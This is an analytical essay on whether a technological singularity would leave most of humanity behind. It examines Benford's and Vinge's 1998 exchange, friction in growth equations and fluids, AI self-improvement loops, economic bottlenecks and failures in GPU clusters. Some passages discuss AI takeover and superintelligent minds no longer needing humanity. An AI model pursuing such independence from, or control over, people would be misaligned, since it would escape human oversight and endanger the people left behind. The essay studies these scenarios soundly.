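# Would a technological singularity be confined to a small part of humanity?

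## What did Benford argue, and how did Vinge reply?

A technological singularity is a period of very fast change brought about by greater-than-human intelligence. In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that most people would take no part in one. He thought any small group that raced ahead would still have to cope with breakdowns, fend off enemies and get physical resources from everyone else. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whose idea Benford was discussing, replied that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. Benford wrote two paragraphs and Vinge five sentences, and neither man separated the several questions their exchange raises.

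### Intelligence explosion, singularity and separation

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Vinge's singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected people to build an ultraintelligent machine, and such machines to design all the later ones. He defined it, in a passage that *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes, as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

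In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, not that anything would become infinite. He added that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. Today the term "intelligence explosion" usually refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, speeding up progress.

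Vinge's singularity is broader than an intelligence explosion. He listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so together, people might link themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Any of the four routes would make progress much faster and force people to discard their old models of how the world works. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for one thing. The distinction matters here because a feedback loop among machines is only one way Vinge's period of fast change could come about.

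Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. This is a much lower standard than Good's machine, and it is partly economic. A system that matches a skilled chip designer but costs ten times as much to run does not meet it. A digital intelligence is a mind that runs as software, so whoever controls the computers can copy it, pause it or run it at a different speed. Both an AGI and an upload, which is a human mind transferred to a computer, would be digital intelligences.

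Separation means that a group of people or machines advances too fast for the rest of society to follow or match. Vinge described something like this in a 2008 interview that David Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He imagined one segment of society absorbing immense changes and then moving away from the rest. This unsettled him, but he did not call it a disaster, because he expected people who were growing smarter to behave better than most past elites. He had been gloomier in 1993, when he wrote that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite." A singularity could happen without separation if very fast change reached everyone at about the same time.

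### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test the idea, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. Thirteen did, but Good, who was also invited, did not. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) set a limit of 1,500 words per comment, and Benford used only a fraction of it. Vinge then answered the commenters one by one, and in September the debate moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, where it stayed open for two weeks. Several other comments touched on Benford's subject. For example, Max More expected slow human institutions to hold back a superintelligence, and Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could keep developing by itself.

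When the debate opened, Hanson asked participants, in *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), to make clear which claims they were debating before they got far into debating them. Benford's comment needs that treatment more than most. Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted it in full on the email list, and it contains at least six claims:

1. Friction removes the runaway. A "simple resistive term" can make any singularity "non-singular", and there are always such terms. The language comes from physics, where the solution to an equation may grow without limit until someone adds a term for friction or electrical resistance.
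2. Failures of power and support interrupt the group that is pulling ahead. Nothing works perfectly, Benford wrote, and "glitches" will break into the separation.
3. Those ahead must protect themselves from those behind. They will need the necessities of life, and they will have to secure them against an outraged humanity, because "envy is eternal".
4. The laws of physics still bind those ahead. They will not fly faster than light or go exploring the galaxy.
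5. Physical power depends on dealing with the rest. The group may pass beyond other people's horizon in its ideas, but commanding physical power "will again depend upon interfacing with the rest of us."
6. Most people neither take part nor notice. If a fraction of humanity does go "beyond view", the bulk of humanity "will barely be aware anyway".

### Where the claims lead

Benford presented these arguments as one case, but they support different conclusions. Friction and power failures would slow a singularity. The laws of physics would keep some feats out of reach, but this limit gives the rest of humanity very little protection, since a group bound by the speed of light may still act faster than every government on Earth. Needing to deal with others for physical power would make those ahead dependent on them, however fast they think. The claim that most people would barely notice a singularity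 suggests that it would be harmless to them, but this inference is weak because people can fail to notice a change that is going to hurt them.

Any of these conclusions can hold without the others. A research group that doubles what it knows every month may still depend on a public utility for electricity, while one that spends fifty years building its own mines, factories and power stations may end up depending on nobody. Hostility is separate too, since people may resent a group intensely without any means of hurting it, or control its entire food supply without resenting it at all. Evidence for one of Benford's claims is therefore not evidence for the rest. Showing that data centres suffer power cuts, for example, does not show that their owners must keep on good terms with the neighbours.

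Benford's reasoning from his last claim to his first also has a problem. He wrote that most of humanity won't take part, "for" every singularity can be made non-singular. But friction slows those who are ahead, which makes them easier to follow. Unless it slows the followers more, it is a reason to expect more people to take part. Perhaps Benford meant only that there would be no true singularity for anyone to take part in, but then it is odd that he spent most of the comment on "those who pass through". He most likely used "singularity" in two senses. He denied that there would be one in the mathematical sense, in which something becomes infinite, but was willing to suppose one in Vinge's looser sense.

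A second tension concerns visibility. Benford has the group ahead travelling "beyond view" of a humanity that barely knows it exists, yet he also says the group needs protection from that humanity's anger. People are not usually angry at something they have not noticed. The two claims can be partly reconciled if "beyond view" describes only the group's ideas, so that outsiders see its buildings and purchases without understanding what goes on inside, or if a hostile minority exists within an indifferent majority. But dealing with the rest of humanity for physical power means buying land, fuel and labour from them, or taking these by force. Most people may never notice if the group needs little, but a large demand would change prices, jobs and politics for people who never joined, so it is hard to see how the group could be both strongly dependent on them and nearly invisible to them.

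### Nielsen's criticisms

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist then at the California Institute of Technology, had written his own comment suggesting that superintelligent machines might not compete with people for the same things. On September 7, 1998, he posted remarks on Benford's comment. He first complained that Benford took a singularity for granted without describing it, and asked which technologies were supposed to bring it about and what the decisive point was. The omission is serious because nobody can judge whether a resistive term is large enough without knowing what it is supposed to resist. A group that depends on surgery and drugs to sharpen its members' minds, for example, will meet quite different breakdowns from a group of programs in a data centre.

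Nielsen then raised two objections to the friction argument. The first was that a superintelligence might bring about the singularity and get around all the resistive terms. The second was that any interruptions might be temporary, and Nielsen asked what would then stop the rest of humanity from following once they ended. The first objection is only a possibility, and it assumes that intelligence can remove the obstacles, which may be true of a software bug but is less true of a shortage of copper. The second is stronger, because interruptions such as power cuts only delay the outcome unless they come often enough to wipe out all the progress made between them. A delay also doesn't determine who will benefit. Nielsen concluded that Benford's main point was "rather questionable" and needed more evidence.

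Nielsen did praise Benford for drawing a sharp line between people who have passed through the singularity and people who have not. This made him see that there are two timescales, one for an individual and one for larger groups. The two need not be closely related, so a writer has to argue for each separately. A single mind might change beyond recognition in an afternoon while the society around it took decades to change. Much of the apparent disagreement about how fast a singularity would be may come from people discussing different timescales.

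Of Benford's last sentence, the one about physical power, Nielsen wrote only that he was not sure what it meant.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge disputed only that sentence. He began by saying that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term would show itself. There might be problems nobody had guessed, but some of the barriers people regard as immutable might also be misconceptions. (His own leading candidate for such a barrier, described in his reply to More, was the difficulty of making very large software systems work.) He agreed that his singularity did not imply that anything would become infinite. He answered Benford's last sentence by saying that "transcendent critters would soon have their own infrastructure" and would then have no great need of the people left behind, whom he called the stay-behinds.

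Benford argued that friction keeps a runaway process finite, which Vinge had never denied. But a finite process could still be a singularity as Vinge or Good understood it, for example if it multiplied the world's scientific output by a thousand in a year and then leveled off. To challenge Vinge's position, Benford would have needed numbers showing that friction keeps the process slow or stops it early.

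Vinge gave no more support for his own claim about infrastructure than Benford had for his. He said that it seemed plausible to him but didn't explain how the machines or people in question would get mines, factories and power stations. He came closest to an argument in his reply to Sandberg, where he predicted an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and so easy to install that even owners of large older systems would have to adopt it. However, people who can easily install equipment can't necessarily make it. A solar panel, for example, can be installed in a day, but making one requires a supply chain that crosses several continents.

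Vinge's wording is also cautious. "Soon" implies that those ahead would depend on others at first, and he denied only that they would be "especially dependent", so some dependence could last. On this reading, Benford could be right about the early period and Vinge about the later one. They disagree about how long the early period lasts and whether those left behind can do anything useful with it.

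This point matters a good deal for Benford's more comforting claims. If those ahead need the rest of humanity, they have a practical reason to trade with it and keep it functioning. Once they have their own supply, that reason weakens or disappears, and any kindness depends on what they happen to value. In 1993 Vinge had named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and had written that even in the best case the goal for those who remained unaltered would be benign treatment. It is surprising, then, that in 1998 he did not dispute Benford's suggestion that most of humanity would barely be aware of what had happened. Perhaps disputing only the last sentence was enough for his purpose, since so much of the rest depends on it.

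Others on the email list discussed whether a partial separation could last. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney proposed the idea of a "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back and still others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long looked like this, with more ideas available than anyone could put to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, thought shear was a fair description of the present but not of what would follow. He argued that an unstable system that feeds on its own growth goes all the way to one side or the other, so nanotechnology under superhuman control would take over either the whole world, not just the rich parts, or none of it. If he is right, Benford's picture of a small advanced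 group beside a largely unaffected majority describes at most a temporary stage. However, Yudkowsky gave a general pattern and no measurements, and many processes that feed on their own growth, such as epidemics, stop well short of reaching everyone.

### People or software

In his 2008 interview, Vinge said that the singularity comes down to "making or becoming" things smarter than humans. In 1998, Benford wrote mostly as though people would become such things themselves. His "small segment" is made up of people, who need food and have neighbours who envy them. Benford (2015) extended the argument to machines in *Fear Not The AI*. He predicted that an AI with ambitions to take over the world would face an "agile, angry, smart species" on that species' own ground, the material world, and he bet that the humans would win.

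Nearly all of the six claims change when they are applied to software instead of people. Enhanced people need food, water, medicine and housing, and they can't be brought back if they are killed. Digital minds need electricity, chips, cooling and buildings, but their operators can keep copies in several countries and restart them after a failure. A power cut that would kill people in a hospital may therefore stop a program for only some hours. But whoever owns the building can switch the program off. A program may also lack the legal rights, bank accounts and relatives that enhanced people have, and its continued running may depend on a contract between two companies.

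Software would also differ from Good's specially bred geniuses in speed and numbers. The geniuses would have taken about twenty years to grow up, and each generation would have had to wait for the one before, whereas software would not need to grow up. Vinge counted a plain upload as only a weak form of superhumanity because it would think faster but no better, yet even an upload would look superhuman from the outside if it ran fast enough. Good had pointed out in 1962 that linked machines could act as a single machine, while the members of a human committee have to communicate by speech.

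What it means to "take part" also depends on whether the greater intelligence belongs to enhanced people or to software. If people enhance themselves, taking part means joining them, and who can do so depends on money, permission and nerve. If the intelligence is software, there may be no human who takes part in the thinking, even among the people who built it, while billions use the results. Benford's prediction that most of humanity would be left out would then come true for a reason he did not give, and we could no longer infer from it who gains.

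Software also starts without a body. Enhanced people could dig a well or string a cable on their first day, but a program can act only through machines that someone has already built and connected to it, or through people it can pay or persuade. Vinge's "soon" must include all the time between designing a power station and running one.

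## Does friction always stop a runaway process?

Benford's first claim was that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. This is the easiest of his six claims to test because part of it is mathematics, and it is false as a general rule. Whether friction stops a runaway process depends on how fast the friction grows and how large the process is at the start.

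### Friction in a growth equation

Suppose x measures something that helps to produce more of itself, such as the research ability of a group of AI systems. Write x′ for the speed at which x grows and x0 for its starting value. If x′ = gx, then x grows at a constant percentage rate. This is exponential growth, and it never becomes infinite in finite time. If x′ = kx², growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate rises with x, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 1/(k·x0), and x becomes infinite at that time.

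Suppose the group also loses a fixed share r of what it has per unit of time, perhaps because machines break down at a steady rate. The equation becomes x′ = kx² − rx, so growth outweighs loss whenever x is larger than r/k. A group that starts below this threshold shrinks towards nothing, while one that starts above it keeps growing and still becomes infinite. Substituting u = 1/x turns the equation into u′ = ru − k, and x becomes infinite when u reaches zero, at time (1/r)·ln(k·x0/(k·x0 − r)).

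With k = r = 1, the threshold is 1 and the results are as follows.

| Starting value | No friction: x′ = x² | Linear friction: x′ = x² − x | Cubic friction: x′ = x² − 0.1x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite at time 2 | dies away | levels off at 10 |
| 1 | infinite at time 1 | stays at 1 | levels off at 10 |
| 1.1 | infinite at time 0.91 | infinite at time 2.40 | levels off at 10 |
| 2 | infinite at time 0.5 | infinite at time 0.69 | levels off at 10 |

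Friction only slightly delays a process that starts at 2, which becomes infinite at time 0.69 instead of 0.5. It would hardly delay one that starts at 10 (0.105 instead of 0.1). Close to the threshold, the same friction has a much larger effect, more than doubling the time that a process starting at 1.1 takes to become infinite.

Friction that rises faster than x², such as cubic friction, always prevents the singularity because it grows faster than the feedback it opposes, which puts a ceiling on growth. If friction rises more slowly than x², the runaway still goes ahead above a certain threshold. Benford's examples, glitches and failures of power and support, sound most like a steady percentage loss, which is linear. To justify the word "always", he would have needed a reason to think that breakdowns get worse faster than the group's growth speeds up. One possible reason is that a very large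 system may have so many interacting parts that its faults multiply.

Even a ceiling may not be much comfort. With the cubic term in the table, a start of 2 reaches 9 by about time 0.75, so it more than quadruples before it levels off. Weaker friction also raises the ceiling. If the coefficient were 0.00001 instead of 0.1, growth would level off at 100,000. Vinge agreed that nothing need become infinite, so he could accept a ceiling that high without retracting anything.

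### Friction in fluids

Benford took his language from physics, where fluids offer a harder test of whether friction stops a runaway process than a single equation for x. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, smooths out differences in speed between neighbouring parts. Mathematicians have asked for decades whether it always prevents the motion from becoming singular, or "blowing up".

Friction does stop the runaway process in the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow. Without viscosity, fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, and the change in speed between them gets steeper until it becomes a sudden jump. With ordinary viscosity, the solution stays smooth for all time. *Singular, finite-time $L^2$ attractors for odd, smooth solutions of Burgers equation* (Miller, 2025) recounts that Eberhard Hopf and Julian Cole independently proved this by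 transforming the equation into the one that describes the spread of heat. This is the kind of case Benford had in mind.

The result depends on how strongly the friction acts on fine detail. Ordinary viscosity damps a ripple that is ten times finer a hundred times more strongly. Mathematicians can weaken this effect by changing a number α, where a ripple n times finer is damped n^(2α) times more strongly. Ordinary viscosity has α = 1. At α = 1/2, a ripple ten times finer is damped only ten times more strongly. Kiselev, Nazarov and Shterenberg (2008) proved in *Blow up and regularity for fractal Burgers equation* that the solution always stays smooth if α is at least 1/2. If α is less than 1/2, some smooth starting motions blow up.

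When α is below 1/2, whether blow-up occurs depends on the size of the start, much as it did with linear friction. Miller proved that a single sine wave of height R in a fluid of viscosity ν must blow up if R/ν is large enough. His formula gives a sufficient ratio of about 206 for α = 1/4, and this ratio grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. A smaller ratio might also cause blow-up.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft, describe three-dimensional fluids with ordinary viscosity. Proving that viscosity always prevents a runaway in these equations would take more than their energy balance and general estimates. Viscosity only removes energy, so the fluid's total energy can't run away, which is a plausible argument for Benford's side. But in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao constructed an altered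 version of the equations that has the same energy balance and still blows up.

No such proof can exist, because a fluid at rest can develop infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The AI company OpenAI proved this in September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and the proof has been checked by computer. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

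In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to produce a proof that blow-up can occur even without an outside force, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. This proof also has a version that a computer can check.

Like Benford, experts who had studied the Navier-Stokes equations for their whole careers trusted friction, and they guessed wrong about what a resistive term would do. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa prepared the way for OpenAI's proof, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

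The fluid examples show only that the presence of friction isn't enough to rule out a runaway process. One also has to know what kind of friction it is, which for AI research means looking at the research itself. A vortex doesn't resemble a research group in any way that would help with prediction. The examples also don't mean that real water can move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop describing them at a small enough scale.

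### Three feedback loops in AI research

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI designs better training methods, better data and better ways to use a trained system. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and building the factories.

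The loops differ in how long each round takes. Davidson and his co-authors put the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a leading AI system, although companies can improve a finished system faster. Once factories adopt a new chip technology, they need many months to make enough chips to matter. Building a new chip factory takes years. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over software research first, since it is entirely virtual and the AI companies already have data on how it is done. Chip production would come last because it involves so much physical work.

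Whether a loop speeds up after AI takes it over depends on its returns. Suppose that researchers double all the effort they have ever put into AI software. This raises the software's quality, meaning how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do. If quality more than doubles, so does the AI workforce, and the next doubling of effort comes sooner. If quality exactly doubles, growth stays exponential. If it less than doubles, each round takes longer, so the process continues but slows.

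This can be put in the same form as the growth equation. If E is the total research effort so far and software quality is proportional to E^λ, then once AI does all the research, E′ is proportional to E^λ. This equation has a singularity when λ is greater than 1.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden that each doubling of research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of effort would take about 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, an infinite series of doublings would take less than eight years. At 0.4, each doubling would take about 50% longer than the last, and there would be no runaway. The range includes both outcomes, so the evidence leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. Davidson and colleagues accordingly give about a 50% chance that the software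 loop would speed up by itself, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

These percentages are estimates of what would happen without regulation, war or other human obstacles. Physical limits would also end the acceleration, but those limits are extremely high. The same report estimates that software improvements could multiply the effective amount of computing by about 10 trillion before reaching them. Better chip technology could add a factor of about a million, and more chip production on Earth another 100,000.

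### Easy gains run out

Hanson had raised the main objection to such loops in 1998, in his comment on Vinge. The argument that a smarter engineer could keep redesigning itself to be smarter still depends on each improvement being no harder than the last. Hanson thought improvements would get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Computers had made chip engineers more capable for decades, yet chips had not begun to improve any faster because, Hanson wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

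Hanson was right that this kind of friction exists, but the estimate of 1.2 already allows for it, because it measures how much quality rose with each doubling of effort while the easy gains were disappearing. Hanson's chip example also differs from an AI loop, because the computers of his time helped engineers with only part of their work and the number of trained engineers grew slowly. If software can do the whole job, better software adds engineers as well as improving their tools.

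A second objection, from *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), has lasted better. Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, materials, skilled workers and regulatory approval. If one of them improves more slowly than the others, it limits the whole process. Hanson argued that even free electricity would have done little for the economy, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes on delivering it. A single technology would have to improve almost every form of capital to bring about very fast growth, and Hanson doubted that any would. He thought that all technologies combined might bring about such growth in about a century and a half.

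AGI comes closer to meeting Hanson's condition than any technology he could point to in 1998, because it would apply to every job that people do by thinking. But it would not directly produce more land or copper. Much of the current disagreement is therefore about how far abundant thinking can make up for shortages of other things.

### Computing power and slow tasks

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers have to train and test systems, which takes computing power that a company can't increase quickly. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

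How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, no amount of thinking can completely replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on thinking and half on computing. If thinking became unlimited and computing stayed the same, a standard formula limits the laboratory's output to 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original. That is about 1.35 times if σ is 0.3, twice if σ is 0.5 and eight times if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Small differences in σ, which is hard to measure, can therefore determine whether the result is a modest improvement or an explosion.

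Better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so software progress eases the limit that computing power puts on further progress. But researchers learn little from some experiments unless they run them at the scale of the largest systems, and those experiments get more expensive as the systems grow.

Slow tasks limit growth differently from scarce inputs. Suppose every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run and is twice as capable as the last. Capability would then grow 16-fold a year, which is very fast but only exponential. Growth would become hyperbolic only if the runs kept getting shorter or the improvements kept getting bigger. AI might well provide both. OpenAI's own account of the Navier–Stokes work suggests that three months is not a firm minimum. The company started training the new system on August 28, put it to work on September 1, and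 replaced it with a further trained version before the proof arrived on September 5.

In the same account, even OpenAI, which has some of the largest computing resources in the world, had to choose where to use them. It started groups of AI agents on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematical questions, and later moved agents off the others to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

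### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models how bottlenecks would affect economic growth. Production in the model consists of many tasks, each of which can use people or machines. The tasks are weak links, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for less of another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, usually 0.3), so total output depends heavily on whichever tasks lag behind.

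They first applied the model to the past. To estimate which tasks machines had done in American industry in each decade since 1950, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list and classify the tasks, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines' productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. But most of the growth in private-sector productivity since 1950 came from moving more tasks to machines. If businesses had used machines only for the tasks already automated by 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have disappeared.

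Their examples of extreme automation give surprisingly small gains. If AI did everything software now does, with infinite productivity, American output would rise by about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did all the cognitive work that remote workers could do, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18%. But these results assume everything else stays the same, and the second is sensitive to σ. In that example, output would rise by half if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

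In the model's projections, automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. If this continues at its historical pace across the economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Actual incomes will not become infinite, but the result matters for Benford's claim because even a model designed around friction produces a runaway once machines take over the last of the weak links. If instead 5% of tasks always need people, the economy gets a large one-time increase, and growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve at that 5%. Like the cubic term, permanent bottlenecks prevent the singularity whatever else improves.

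The historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halved its estimate of how fast automation had proceeded, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the private sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. History is also an uncertain guide to a technology that might do almost every task. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, and expects at least 30%, mainly because of automation coming sooner than they allow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks.

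How long people will remain necessary for the last few tasks is, I think, the crux.

Tasks such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night could need people for decades, or robots could learn them soon after AI learns the rest.

Bottlenecks also slow some things much more than others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Rapid economic growth requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, but breaking one link is enough to do serious damage. A system that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack banks long before it had much effect on growth. Benford's resistive term would not protect against such an attack.

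### Signs of acceleration

The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds research up. Suppose AI led a quarter of a company's research, and the steps had to be done one after another. If AI's quarter took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI could also help with the work that people lead.

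Faster programming doesn't necessarily bring a matching rise in finished software, because writing code is only one limit on how much software reaches users. But commercial releases are an imperfect guide to AI research, because a laboratory can use an improved training method internally without finding customers for it.

Those who expect faster change point to mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI system made by his employer, Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reason for alarm, which is that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Progress also came much faster than expert forecasters had expected. According to Understanding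 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, they had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as finding a faster algorithm, where a computer can check each attempt with little computation. It is weaker where testing an attempt requires a long and expensive training run. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that skill at such problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The 2026 results make a fast software loop more likely than it seemed a year earlier, but they provide much less evidence about the chip loops, where most of the slow physical tasks are.

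### Slowing a process and confining it

Benford concluded from friction that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity. In the growth equation, whether this follows depends on the form of friction. Take two groups that do not affect each other, one starting at 0.9 and the other at 1.1. Without friction, both become infinite, the larger at time 0.91 and the smaller at 1.11, so the smaller group is left out only briefly. With linear friction, the larger group still becomes infinite, at time 2.40, while the smaller one shrinks toward zero. With cubic friction, both level off at 10, with the smaller group about 0.22 time units behind.

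Benford wanted one resistive term both to remove the singularity and to confine it to a few. In this example, friction confines the singularity to a few only when it fails to stop the leaders. Friction that removes the singularity also lets the others catch up.

Real frictions include some of each kind. The cost of a large training run is a threshold, because a group that can't afford one can't start the loop. New ideas also get harder to find, which slows everyone and probably slows the leaders most, because they have already used up the easy ones.

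The kind of bottleneck also affects how many people are involved. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it needed many more chip factories, power would spread across a much wider industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states. On this view, a slower explosion would need more people.

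## Would breakdowns interrupt a group that was pulling ahead?

Benford's second claim was that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power and support would interrupt a group that was pulling ahead. Breakdowns already interrupt large AI training runs, sometimes several times a day. Companies have published enough about these failures to show when a breakdown stops the work and when it only raises its cost.

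### Failures in large clusters

AI companies train their systems on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. One GPU is fairly reliable, but large clusters have so many that failures are routine. If each of 50,000 GPUs fails once in five years, one fails about every 53 minutes. If recovery takes five minutes, the cluster loses roughly a tenth of its time. Work would stop altogether only if recovery took as long as the gap between failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that, with 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would probably come in less than half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

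One fault can stop thousands of healthy processors because they work in step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, explains that a single GPU failure or communication error can interrupt the whole job. Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained system. After a failure, they resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

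The best-known case is Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, which used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. That is one interruption for every 5.8 years that a single GPU runs, close to the five years in the example. More than 90% of the time was still useful, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The same paper gives 97% useful time for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3 used.

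Part of the improvement comes from detecting faults sooner. By default, a common training program waits about ten minutes before treating a machine that has stopped responding as lost. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's inspection system detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a crashed network card in 30. Owners can also make failures rarer. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. They also kept machines that had failed before out of large runs, because those machines often failed again even after repair.

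Benford was right that such frictions never run out. At Meta, faulty GPU computation was once the leading cause of interruptions. After engineers reduced it to fourth place, memory faults became the most common cause, and faults in devices attached to the servers rose from almost nothing to 18% of interruptions.

### When size makes breakdowns worse

In a cluster of GPUs that work in step, breakdowns get worse faster than the cluster grows, though Benford gave no reason to expect this of a group. Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the number of failures, and each failure leaves twice as many GPUs idle, so the lost work quadruples. Recovery also gets slower. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

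They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44% of its time for useful work. It would do the work of 44,000 GPUs that never failed, while the 32,000-GPU job did the work of nearly 31,000, so tripling the hardware would raise output by less than half. If recovery stayed at 10 minutes, output would reach a ceiling of the kind Benford imagined. It would peak at 90,000 GPUs and fall to zero at 180,000, when the cluster would spend all its time restarting.

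Meta raised the ceiling by dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the system in training. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. That replica then copies the current state of the others before rejoining them. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the quality of the finished system, although they inferred this from experiments with only 256 GPUs.

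Faults that go unnoticed are harder to deal with. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 of the 678 interruptions involved corrupted numbers. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of two trillion suddenly became enormous. Checkpoints give less protection against these faults because any checkpoint saved after the corruption contains it.

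### How often AI agents fail

A cluster can run perfectly while the AI on it makes mistakes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

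The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

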